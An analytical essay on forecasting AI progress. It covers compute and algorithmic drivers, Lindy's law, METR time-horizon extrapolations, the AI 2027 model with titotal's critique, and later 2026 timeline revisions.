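Whichever measure forecasters choose, they have to decide how long its trend will last. They understand some of what makes AI more capable, such as the money companies spend on chips, but not all of it. They can model the causes they know and estimate when each will run out, or they can ignore the causes and use a rule that estimates how much longer the trend will last from its age alone.

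### Four drivers

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is the easiest driver to measure. It grows mainly because companies buy more and better chips, so money is one limit on its growth. A $10 billion budget that tripled every year would exceed $2 trillion in five years and the world's annual economic output in nine.

Better algorithms and data let a company reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. But part of this progress depends on training runs getting larger. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a small scale of training and 26 times as efficient with thirty times more compute. Some of the apparent progress from new ideas may therefore come from a few old ideas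 that help more as training runs grow, and that progress would stop if the runs stopped growing.

Much of the rest may come from data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined the public training recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 in small training runs. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold over six years, or only about 1.9-fold a year. The experiment left out private methods and everything after pretraining, so it doesn't refute Epoch's guess, but it suggests how uncertain that guess is.

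The other two drivers are reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, and inference compute, which a model uses each time it does a task. Reinforcement learning gets expensive once it takes up a large share of the training budget. Inference spending stops being worthwhile when an AI costs more than the person it replaces. Epoch AI notes that both grew during the same few months that models began to reason at length, so it is hard to tell from public scores how much each contributed.

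### If growth in compute slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned some of these causes into a forecast. In their model, a time horizon depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of algorithms A. Growth rates of multiplied quantities add, so

growth of horizon = ε · (growth of C + growth of A)

Growth here means the yearly change in the logarithm, and ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when the product A·C rises by 1%.

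Algorithms improve because researchers run experiments, which use an amount of compute E:

dA/dt is proportional to A^(1−β) · E^λ

A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. Dividing by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This stays steady only if the top and bottom grow equally fast, which gives

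growth of A = (λ/β) · growth of E

If training and experiments each take a fixed share of a company's compute, the equations combine into

growth of horizon = ε · (1 + λ/β) · growth of compute

From 2019 to 2025 both growth rates were roughly constant, so ε must have been constant too. The horizon's growth is then proportional to the growth of compute. If compute growth halved, METR's original doubling time of seven months would become fourteen.

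Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which compute keeps growing at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. Under this projection, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability it arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of their doublings fall in the slow period. If the doubling time goes from seven months to fourteen, a milestone three doublings away is delayed by 21 months, and one eight doublings away by almost five years.

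To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share training methods. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after an adjustment for how Meta had trained the Llama models. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much compute lengthens the horizon about 2.8-fold. The line flattened slightly at the top. When the team allowed for such diminishing returns, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

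That experiment tests ε but not the link between compute and algorithms, and the effect of a compute slowdown depends heavily on that link. The team's estimates imply that algorithms supplied roughly half of the growth in A·C. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate, halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by only about a quarter. Straight-line trends in compute and horizons can't show whether algorithms would keep that pace, for the same reason that cost data couldn't distinguish Moore's law from Wright's.

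Whitfill and colleagues found that halving compute growth would still slow the horizon's growth by about 45% if progress also depends on human researchers. But that check used the growth of OpenAI's staff and left out AI systems that do research. They state that their main model fails once such systems can drive progress without more compute.

The model may already be failing. METR's latest doubling time is about 110 days, roughly half the original, so proportionality would require compute to have grown nearly twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the recent speed-up at Anthropic, and Epoch AI describes a year in which capabilities rose without much growth in training compute. Compute for experiments could have grown faster than compute for training, in which case the model would still be partly right. I trust the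 model much more for the direction of the effect than for the dates.

### Does reinforcement learning give only a one-time gain?

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord argued that reinforcement learning had produced gains that took little compute and couldn't be repeated. The main evidence was a pair of OpenAI graphs of scores on AIME, a mathematics contest for school students. Letting a model use 100 times as much inference compute raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

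Companies could afford such increases because their spending on reinforcement learning started from almost nothing. The table shows how each tenfold increase in that spending changes the total cost of training, with the cost of pretraining set at 1 unit.

| Reinforcement learning before | Total before | Total after a tenfold increase | Rise in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
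| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

Each increase yields roughly the same improvement, but the third requires far more compute than the first two combined. A chart from the company xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 had already reached the third row in July 2025. Ord thought the other leading companies were close behind, and that after perhaps one more tenfold increase, no gains would be left that required little extra compute.

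The arithmetic is right, but the 10,000-fold figure is uncertain. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and that the slopes come from only a few data points. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one set of smaller experiments, an improved method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as an older one. OpenAI had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of its costs, so its early results may be a poor guide to what is possible.

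A year after Ord's essay, METR's time horizons were still doubling about every 110 days. This is evidence against a quick end to progress, but the gain from reinforcement learning could still have been a one-time gain, since another cause could have kept the trend going.

### Are longer tasks getting unaffordable?

If companies improve results by letting models think longer, they pay for the improvement every time someone uses the model. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic trained to reason, with the earlier model it was probably based on. Longer reasoning accounted for 63%, 82% and 92% of the improvement on three benchmarks. The rest came from the reasoning model doing better with the same amount of text.

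In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asked whether spending was inflating METR's trend. Ord used a METR graph of time horizon against spending to calculate each model's hourly cost, which is the spending needed to reach a horizon divided by the horizon's length in human hours. At their most economical, the models ranged from $0.40 an hour to $40 an hour for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Costs were much higher near the longest horizon a model could reach, at $350 an hour for o3. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord called this moderate evidence that unsustainable spending was behind part of the trend, but warned that METR's prices for OpenAI's models were only estimates.

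Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, replied that a higher bill alone isn't a warning sign, since an engineer also charges eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task. If an AI's cost stays at the same fraction of the human cost as its tasks get longer, companies can repeat the gain indefinitely. If the fraction rises, the gain is one-time, because the AI stops being worth using once it costs about as much as a human. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was repeatable, but illustrated the argument with invented data.

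The distinction is useful, but it doesn't answer Ord by itself. An hourly cost is already divided by human time, so if it is rising, the fraction is rising too. The disagreement is about whether the hourly costs are right. In the comments, Greenblatt objected, and Ord accepted, that METR's graph shows how an agent does when it is stopped early, rather than the best it could do on a small budget. An agent that finishes its work just before the money runs out looks useless at every lower budget.

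Ord's calculation also divides the budget by too short a task length. METR's 50% horizon depends partly on successes at tasks much longer than the horizon, so the budget has to cover those tasks too. An analyst who used METR's records of individual runs found that GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method needs a budget of more than $10 for a horizon in that range. Across the leading models, success at a task near the horizon cost about 3% of what a person would charge, with no upward trend. Capping the AI's budget at 1/32 of the human cost barely changed the doubling time.

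Models probably succeed more often at the cheaper tasks of any given length, so 3% may be too low for ordinary work. But this bias could hide a steep rise only if it got much worse with each new model, and Greenblatt's side has the better evidence. According to Epoch AI, the price of a fixed level of capability also falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. A task that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it might cost $500 two years later. High prices at release would then delay widespread use by a year or two but not prevent it.

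### Starting from the task

These models all start from how AI has improved so far. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that this works for tasks AI can already do to some extent, but not for tasks it can't do at all. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table to show what AI could do. It didn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions about a text. Someone extrapolating from that table would have predicted improvements in the abilities it listed and missed the ones that mattered most by 2025.

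Erdil thinks economists still make this mistake. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. He started from the share of work that language models could affect, about 20%, assumed that companies would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of that, and applied a modest saving to the automated work. Erdil considers this reasonable for a technology that is just a better version of 2024's language models, but a poor forecast of AI in ten years.

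The alternative is to start from the human brain, which proves that the task is possible. Erdil assumed that the brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second, or about 10^24 by the age of 30. AI companies had already used that much in training, so they lacked a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one using at most 10^45 calculations, a limit derived from physics. Humanity had used between 10^26 and 10^30 so far. Erdil spread the probability of success evenly over the factors of ten between those figures and 10^45, and expected the total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. That growth covers three of the remaining 15 to 19 factors of ten, which gives a 16 to 20% chance of success. Halving the upper figure to allow for doubts about the model gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, which Erdil regarded as conservative.

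This estimate depends mostly on the even spread. If the upper limit were 10^35, the same method could give 60%. The estimate also relies on a trend, since the thousandfold increase comes from extrapolating compute. I think Erdil is right that a list of current abilities is a bad guide to future ones. But the brain is better evidence that AI can do a task than of when it will, and METR's trend line, published in March 2025, has at least been tested against more than a year of new data.

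### When one driver replaces another

Many trends have continued after the drivers that people thought were behind them faded. Some forecasters describe a recurring pattern in which critics correctly point out that a driver is near its limit, but the trend continues because something else takes over. The long curve is then a series of S-curves, one for each driver. On this view, people who study drivers closely tend to be too pessimistic, because they can see the limits of the current driver but not what will replace it.

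Recent AI progress is a good example. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had similar pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Pretraining had seemed finished as a source of progress, and Ord's 2025 argument assumed it had stalled, but it then recovered. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, interprets OpenAI's published losses as confirmation that pretraining isn't plateauing, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that the losses began falling much faster in early 2026.

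Companies also look for replacements, which is a reason to expect them. They want better models, whether or not those come from bigger pretraining runs, so they move money and researchers to whatever works best at the time. Anthropic raised this as a problem for proposals to limit pretraining. As Lorica reports, a limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

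Replacements may not arrive at regular intervals. A critic pointed out that the argument predicts a series of S-curves but not how long the flat stretches between them will last. Suppose each driver adds six doublings to the time horizon before it fades. If a new one arrives every two years, the horizon doubles three times a year on average. If the next one takes six years to arrive, the average over that period falls to one. For the overall trend to stay exponential, each driver has to add about as many doublings as the last, and the gaps between drivers have to stay about the same length. The incentive to look for replacements doesn't guarantee either. Ge and colleagues' theorem about multiplied S-curves doesn't show that replacements will keep arriving on schedule, because it fixes the number of technologies in advance.

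The critic mentioned the "AI winters", long periods when funding and interest collapsed. Somebody replied that the winters don't show up in a graph of how well computers played chess. That is a fair reply for chess, where faster computers helped even when research was out of fashion, but it is less reassuring for abilities that needed a new idea.

In other historical cases, no new driver replaced the old one. Jets replaced propellers, but nothing replaced the last engine to hold the air speed record. World population has grown by about a billion every twelve years for the last six decades, which is close to a straight line. People who cite trends that continued have usually picked them because they continued. The argument's main defender ultimately claimed only that simple extrapolation deserves some weight alongside the study of drivers. Hardly anyone disputes that, but people disagree about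 how much weight it deserves.

Another participant in that discussion said that people often confuse whether a trend will bend with when it will. A trend will almost certainly bend, since exponential growth soon exceeds any physical limit. A thousand people whose numbers grew by 0.9% a year would outnumber the atoms in the observable universe within 20,000 years. But the date of the bend is very hard to predict, as with the logistic fits to METR's data. The participant guessed that forecasters should lean slightly toward an early bend, but thought that knowledge of the particular case usually matters far more, and wasn't sure that enough is known about AI.

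### Lindy's law

When forecasters know too little about a trend's causes, Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay on sigmoids recommends Lindy's law as a default. This is the rule that a process will typically last about as long again as it already has. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott gave the idea an exact form.

Suppose a trend is a years old and will last T years in total. If we happen to be looking at it at a random moment in its life, the fraction that has already passed, a/T, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend will last at least t more years if T is at least a + t, which means that a/T is at most a/(a + t). A number that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 has a probability of a/(a + t) of being at or below a/(a + t). So

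chance of lasting at least t more years = a / (a + t)

Alexander gives the example of a geyser with a sign showing the time since it last erupted. If the sign shows ten minutes, the chance of an eruption in the next hour is 60/70, or 86%. If it shows 100,000 years, the chance is about one in 900 million.

Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, usually considered the start of the era of scaling up language models, so it is seven years old. That gives it a 2/9 (22%) chance of ending within two years and a 7/14 (50%) chance of lasting at least seven more.

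Alexander writes that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median. The mean is infinite. To calculate it, one adds up the chance of survival over all future years, and up to t years ahead the sum is

a · ln(1 + t/a)

which grows without limit as t does. A small chance of an absurdly long life dominates the mean, so a forecaster who uses this rule should work with the median or with the chance of reaching a particular date.

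The results depend heavily on when the trend began:

| Trend counted from | Age | Ends within one year | Ends within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start of the scaling era in 2019 | 7 years | 13% | 22% |
| The speed-up in Epoch's index, April 2024 | 2.7 years | 27% | 43% |
| A break 18 months ago | 1.5 years | 40% | 57% |
| The break in OpenAI's loss, February 2026 | 10 months | 55% | 71% |

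These rows are consistent because they are about different trends. The law gives the time until a trend changes, whether it speeds up or slows down. Someone who thinks METR's seven-month doubling time was replaced by a faster one in 2024 can't also say that a seven-year-old trend is still running, unless "trend" just means that AI keeps improving quickly. In that case, the 22% is the chance that fast progress stops, and it can't be used to predict whether horizons will double every seven months or every four.

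### Is this a random moment?

The derivation assumes that the present is a random point in the trend's life. This assumption is often false, and the error matters. For example, the formula gives a healthy seven-year-old child a 22% chance of dying before the age of nine. We know that figure is far too high because we know how long people live. The law is meant for cases where we lack such knowledge.

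People also ask about a trend once it has become impressive, rather than at random moments. If the number of people forecasting AI doubled every year until the trend ended, half of all the forecasting would happen in the final year, and most forecasters who used the formula would greatly overestimate how long the trend would last. Nobody knows whether interest in AI will follow that pattern, though it has grown along with AI.

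The formula also relies on more assumptions than it appears to. It is almost the same as Laplace's rule, which Davidson modified for AGI. After n failures, that rule puts the chance of t more failures in a row at (n + 1)/(n + 1 + t), which approaches a/(a + t) as the trials get shorter. The formula therefore shares the weakness that led Davidson to modify the rule: it gives unreasonable answers when a trend has just begun. For example, it gives a trend that is one day old an even chance of ending tomorrow. As with Laplace's rule, the remedy is to start with some knowledge of how long such trends tend to last, if a suitable reference class exists.

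Under Lindy's law, a trend's yearly risk of ending is about 1/a, where a is its age in years, so the risk falls from 14% at seven years to 7% at fourteen. That makes sense for a book that has stayed in print because people like it. The most serious objection to applying the law to AI is that a trend that consumes a limited resource becomes more likely to end as it ages, because each year leaves less of the resource. If AI progress depends on budgets that can't keep tripling, its age is partly a reason to expect it to end.

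A forecaster can combine Lindy's law with what is known about a trend's causes. Alexander says that people who model the inputs to AI expect companies to be able to keep scaling at the current rate for a few more years. A forecaster who accepts this, and takes "a few" to mean about two, should put the chance that the trend ends within two years below the 22% that Lindy's law gives, and the chance that it ends in the three years after that above the law's 19%. How far above depends on how likely they think it is that another driver of progress will be ready by then.

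## How much does the choice of growth model change a forecast?

Forecasters who expect AI to keep improving still have to choose a growth model before they can predict when it will reach a given level. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The table shows how long each growth model takes to get from there to a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours).

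| Growth model | Horizon after one year | After three years | Time to a working month | Time to a working year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, adding 11 hours a year | 23 hours | 45 hours | 14 years | 181 years |
| Logistic, with a ceiling of 100 hours | 31 hours | 83 hours | never | never |
| Exponential, doubling every 7 months | 39 hours | 420 hours | 27 months | 52 months |
| Superexponential, first doubling in 7 months | 41 hours | 1,400 hours | 23 months | 38 months |
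| Exponential, doubling every 3.6 months | 120 hours | 12,000 hours | 14 months | 27 months |

Under exponential growth, the wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings. Going from 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes log₂(167/12), or 3.8, doublings, and reaching a working year takes 7.4. On the superexponential curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the first n doublings take 7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + …, or 70 · (1 − 0.9^n), months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 70 months. The linear curve adds 11 hours every year, because the horizon rose from one hour to 12 in the previous year. The logistic curve would double every seven months if it had no ceiling.

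After one year, every curve except the fastest lies between 23 and 41 hours, a much narrower range than METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6. After three years, the highest of those four curves is about 30 times the lowest.

At first, the current doubling time affects a forecast more than whether the doublings will get shorter. Switching from METR's original seven months to its latest figure, 3.6 months, makes the forecast reach a time horizon of one working month 13 months sooner. Letting the seven-month doublings shrink makes it reach that horizon only three or four months sooner. This superexponential curve takes almost five years to catch up with the 3.6-month exponential, at a horizon of about 330 working years, and becomes infinite 13 months later.

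A ceiling makes little difference when the target is far below it. With a ceiling of 1,000 hours instead of 100, the logistic curve would reach a working month in 28 months, less than two months after the exponential, but it would never reach a working year.

A forecast also depends on the starting time horizon. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. At seven months per doubling, models would reach a horizon of one working month in 35 months if the true starting horizon was 5.3 hours, and in nine months if it was 66. Under exponential growth, an error in the starting horizon shifts every later date by the same amount, whereas the shift from an error in the doubling time grows with each doubling.

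### METR's forecast for one-month tasks

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend to an AI time horizon of one working month. They chose a month partly because new employees need roughly that long to become useful, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn the background to a job as they do. Their central estimate for reaching that horizon was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide.

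The interval comes from a sensitivity analysis. For each source of error, the team changed the data at random 10,000 times and recorded when the new trend line reached 167 hours. They resampled the tasks, the runs and the AI models, multiplied the human times by random factors, and varied the statistical settings. Few of the resulting trend lines had doubling times much longer than eight months, so the dates stayed close together. The paper gives the interval as mid-2028 to mid-2030 in its discussion but mid-2028 to mid-2031 in its introduction.

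Both intervals show only how precisely the existing data determine the line. They leave out future changes in the trend and the difference between METR's tasks and real work, which the team thought accounted for most of its uncertainty. When the team used only AI models from 2024 and 2025, half the probability fell in 2027 or even late 2026, before the main interval begins. The team had little confidence in this faster line because it rested on seven AI models, but METR's later doubling times have been closer to this faster rate than to seven months.

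If the gap between test tasks and real work stays constant, it only delays the forecast date. A check by Kwa and colleagues suggests that the gap might stay constant. They scored their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the task. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks.

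### The AI 2027 timelines model

METR's trend also underlies a much more famous forecast, *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a future in which AI takes over coding at a leading company in early 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median dates were somewhat later. In a supplement, they estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

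The forecasters Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic chose the settings. The simpler of their two methods started in 2025 with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of about 4.5 months. Each forecaster assigned a 40 to 45% probability to exponential growth and about the same to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. For the time horizon a superhuman coder would need, Jurkovic chose 1.5 months and Lifland chose ten years.

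| Required 80% horizon | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |

The disagreement about the required horizon changes the forecast date by 28 months on the exponential curve, but by only eight months on the superexponential curve, because its last few doublings are so short.

The model then shortened all these waits, on the assumption that AI would increasingly speed up AI research. This applied to both curves, so even the "exponential" one was faster than exponential in calendar time. With every setting at Lifland's median, the full model forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027 on the superexponential curve and in September 2028, 20 months later, on the exponential curve.

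### titotal's critique

The pseudonymous physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out the formula behind the superexponential branch. If the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one takes a fraction α less time, a horizon that starts at H₀ will after time t be

H = H₀ / (1 − α·t/T₀)^k, where k = −ln 2 / ln(1 − α)

This is hyperbolic growth, with a k of about 6.6 when α is 0.1. The horizon becomes infinite after T₀/α, which is 45 months here, or around the start of 2029. The formula gives a complex number for 2030, so it can't be used to forecast that year.

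The starting horizon doesn't affect the date when the superexponential curve reaches an infinite horizon. A Reddit user reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter than the original. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035. On the superexponential curve alone, before any speed-up from AI research, the shorter start delays reaching a ten-year horizon by only about eight months.

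The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a weaker AI must have a longer doubling time. By that rule, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need 16 years for its next doubling and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

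That deals with the nanoseconds, but the forecast still depends heavily on α, which the original model fixed at 10%. Lifland later estimated α from how much harder coding projects seemed to get as they got longer. Comparing projects that take hours with ones that take weeks gave about 7%, and comparing weeks with years gave about 30%. In the worked example at the start of this section, the horizon would become infinite after 100 months at 7% and after 23 months at 30%.

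titotal also thought the reasons for expecting superexponential growth were weak. The group had argued that companies now release models sooner after training them, but withdrew this when titotal pointed out that it implies slower growth, not faster. It still relies on the argument that long tasks share skills and the argument that AI will eventually have an infinite horizon. It now thinks the superexponential curve deserved more than 45%.

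METR's data couldn't settle this. titotal fitted them with two superexponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, and could hardly tell the fits apart. For 2030, one curve predicts an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend by giving a plausible reason to ignore some of the data:

| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
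|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential branch, Jurkovic's settings | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| A gentler superexponential curve | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's original exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Logistic, with a ceiling of 10 hours | never | never |

titotal endorsed none of them, and the AI Futures Project agreed that many different lines fit. The two fastest have since failed, because mid-2026 passed without a superhuman coder. The others remain possible, so the data available in 2025 allowed anything from 2027 to never.

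The forecasters' other method, which they preferred, began with a logistic curve for scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that AI scores would level off at 2.0, above the 1.5 they expected from the best human. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the curve had almost levelled off already, which implied that AI would never match the best human. Lifland and Jurkovic had reported that changing the ceiling made little difference, but they had tried only values from 1.75 to 2.25, all above the best human's expected score. In the simulation, however, each forecaster replaced the date from the curve with a personal estimate.

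### A bug worth nine months

titotal found an outright mistake by running the model backward. The model multiplied the speed of research by about 1.1 at the start, for the help AI already gave, and by 8.5 once a superhuman coder arrived. Halfway there, it used √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.1. Extended back to 2022 with Jurkovic's settings, the multiplier was about 0.6, as if researchers would have worked faster with no AI at all. Lifland had meant to apply the rule only to the extra speed, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.9, at the halfway point.

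Fixing this delayed the median date by nine months. With other corrections and improvements, many prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, the median with Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The 27-month shift in the median was larger than the 20-month gap between the model's two main curves.

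titotal concluded that people shouldn't base life decisions on models with so little support, and should look for plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project replied that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Law school, for example, costs a lot at first and pays off over a career, so someone who enrols without thinking about AGI is in effect assuming that it is far away. This is a good reason to make a forecast, but not a reason to make a complicated one. METR had 11 data points, and titotal counted at least nine adjustable numbers in the full version of the simpler method. A forecaster could have shown the same uncertainty more clearly with two or three simple curves.

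### New structure and new data

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the old model. With Lifland's parameters set to their medians, it forecast a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the old model's superexponential branch did. Both forecasts assumed superexponential growth in time horizons, so the difference had other causes.

About two of the five years came from projecting that AI would speed up research less. The old model had assumed that if AI permanently doubled researchers' output, algorithms would improve twice as fast forever, whereas the new one allowed for ideas getting harder to find. Another year came from slower projected growth in computing power and staff, and another from counting the computing power that experiments need. Updated settings added the last year. New data showing that 80% horizons had grown more slowly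 than the old model predicted accounted for 0.6 of that year, or only about an eighth of the whole shift.

The choice of curve still mattered a great deal in the new model. Daniel Kokotajlo, the first author of *AI 2027*, found that replacing the superexponential curve with an exponential one moved the forecast for full automation of coding from 2029 to 2034, with nothing else changed. With the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, the exponential curve gave 2030. That is only a year later than the superexponential forecast, but the two imply very different futures after that.

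In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR reduced the model to eight parameters. This simpler version predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032, so producing a late date didn't require the original model's full complexity.

New data mattered much more in the next revision. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) added METR's revised tasks and newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his to 4.5. They forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that a company would give up all its human programmers to keep. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

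Part of Kokotajlo's change came from judgement. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also cut the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, which would take about six months on an exponential curve with a four-month doubling time. The revised doubling time probably accounts for most of the rest.

By August, the group wanted a measure that depended less on the disputed growth curve. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that disagreement about superexponential growth could lead to "vastly different predictions", and that nobody knew what horizon full automation required. They instead used coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Their simple model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, since an uplift of 1 means AI gives no speedup.

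Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the uplift of an automated coder at 20, and the doubling time of the extra speed (the uplift minus 1) at five months. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. An uplift target is easier to interpret than a time horizon, but the starting value is harder to measure. A METR study found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 would delay the date by almost a year.

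The group also extrapolated AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because the extrapolations of time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave about the same date. However, Kokotajlo chose the settings for all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that existing views may have influenced such choices. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasters would be.

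### The November 2026 forecasts

Three months later, the group moved its forecasts sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. They defined this as an AI so good that a company would rather use it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%.

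The main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They used several methods to work out what it implied:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
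|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Continuing the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |

The last three methods assume no further acceleration from AI doing research, yet two of them still give a date in 2027, so that forecast doesn't depend entirely on a superexponential curve. But the methods rely heavily on the same recent data from one company.

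The February date is the least secure. To get it, the group ran its model with many combinations of settings and kept only the runs that matched the new estimate. This method assumes that the estimate is accurate and the model's structure is sound, even though such a speed-up was very unlikely under the model. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the total speed-up were only 1.3-fold, which would make AI's contribution even smaller. The group also tried keeping only runs in which AI's contribution had been 1.2-fold in May, and got later dates. The group was still trying to work out where the model had gone wrong.

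Surprising new data prompted this revision, but the model's structure determined how far the dates moved. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to one structural assumption, that getting from automating AI research to outperforming experts in nearly every field takes only more AI research. People who expect slower progress often think this step will require data from outside AI, which may take a long time to collect. METR's assessment of Anthropic contains no evidence on this point. Tadepalli also suspects that part of the speed-up came from more computing power for experiments. If so, the speed-up can continue only if that computing power keeps growing.

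In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and points out that small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift the date a lot. Mowshowitz would still be surprised if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows AI development.

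## How accurate have extrapolations of AI trends been?

Most forecasts based on these growth models are for dates still years away. A few of the forecast dates have passed or nearly arrived, and one older, very steady trend in AI has broken.

### The 2018 trend in computing power

In May 2018, OpenAI reported in *AI and Compute* that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is 11.5-fold growth a year. OpenAI saw several reasons the trend might continue, but expected cost to limit it eventually.

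The trend in training compute ended almost at once. The largest training run in the data was for AlphaGo Zero, a program from October 2017 that plays the board game Go. If the trend had continued, the largest run by May 2020 would have used more than 500 times as much computing power. GPT-3, released that month and one of the largest models of its time, used only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI later estimated that training compute for leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, doubling every five to six months.

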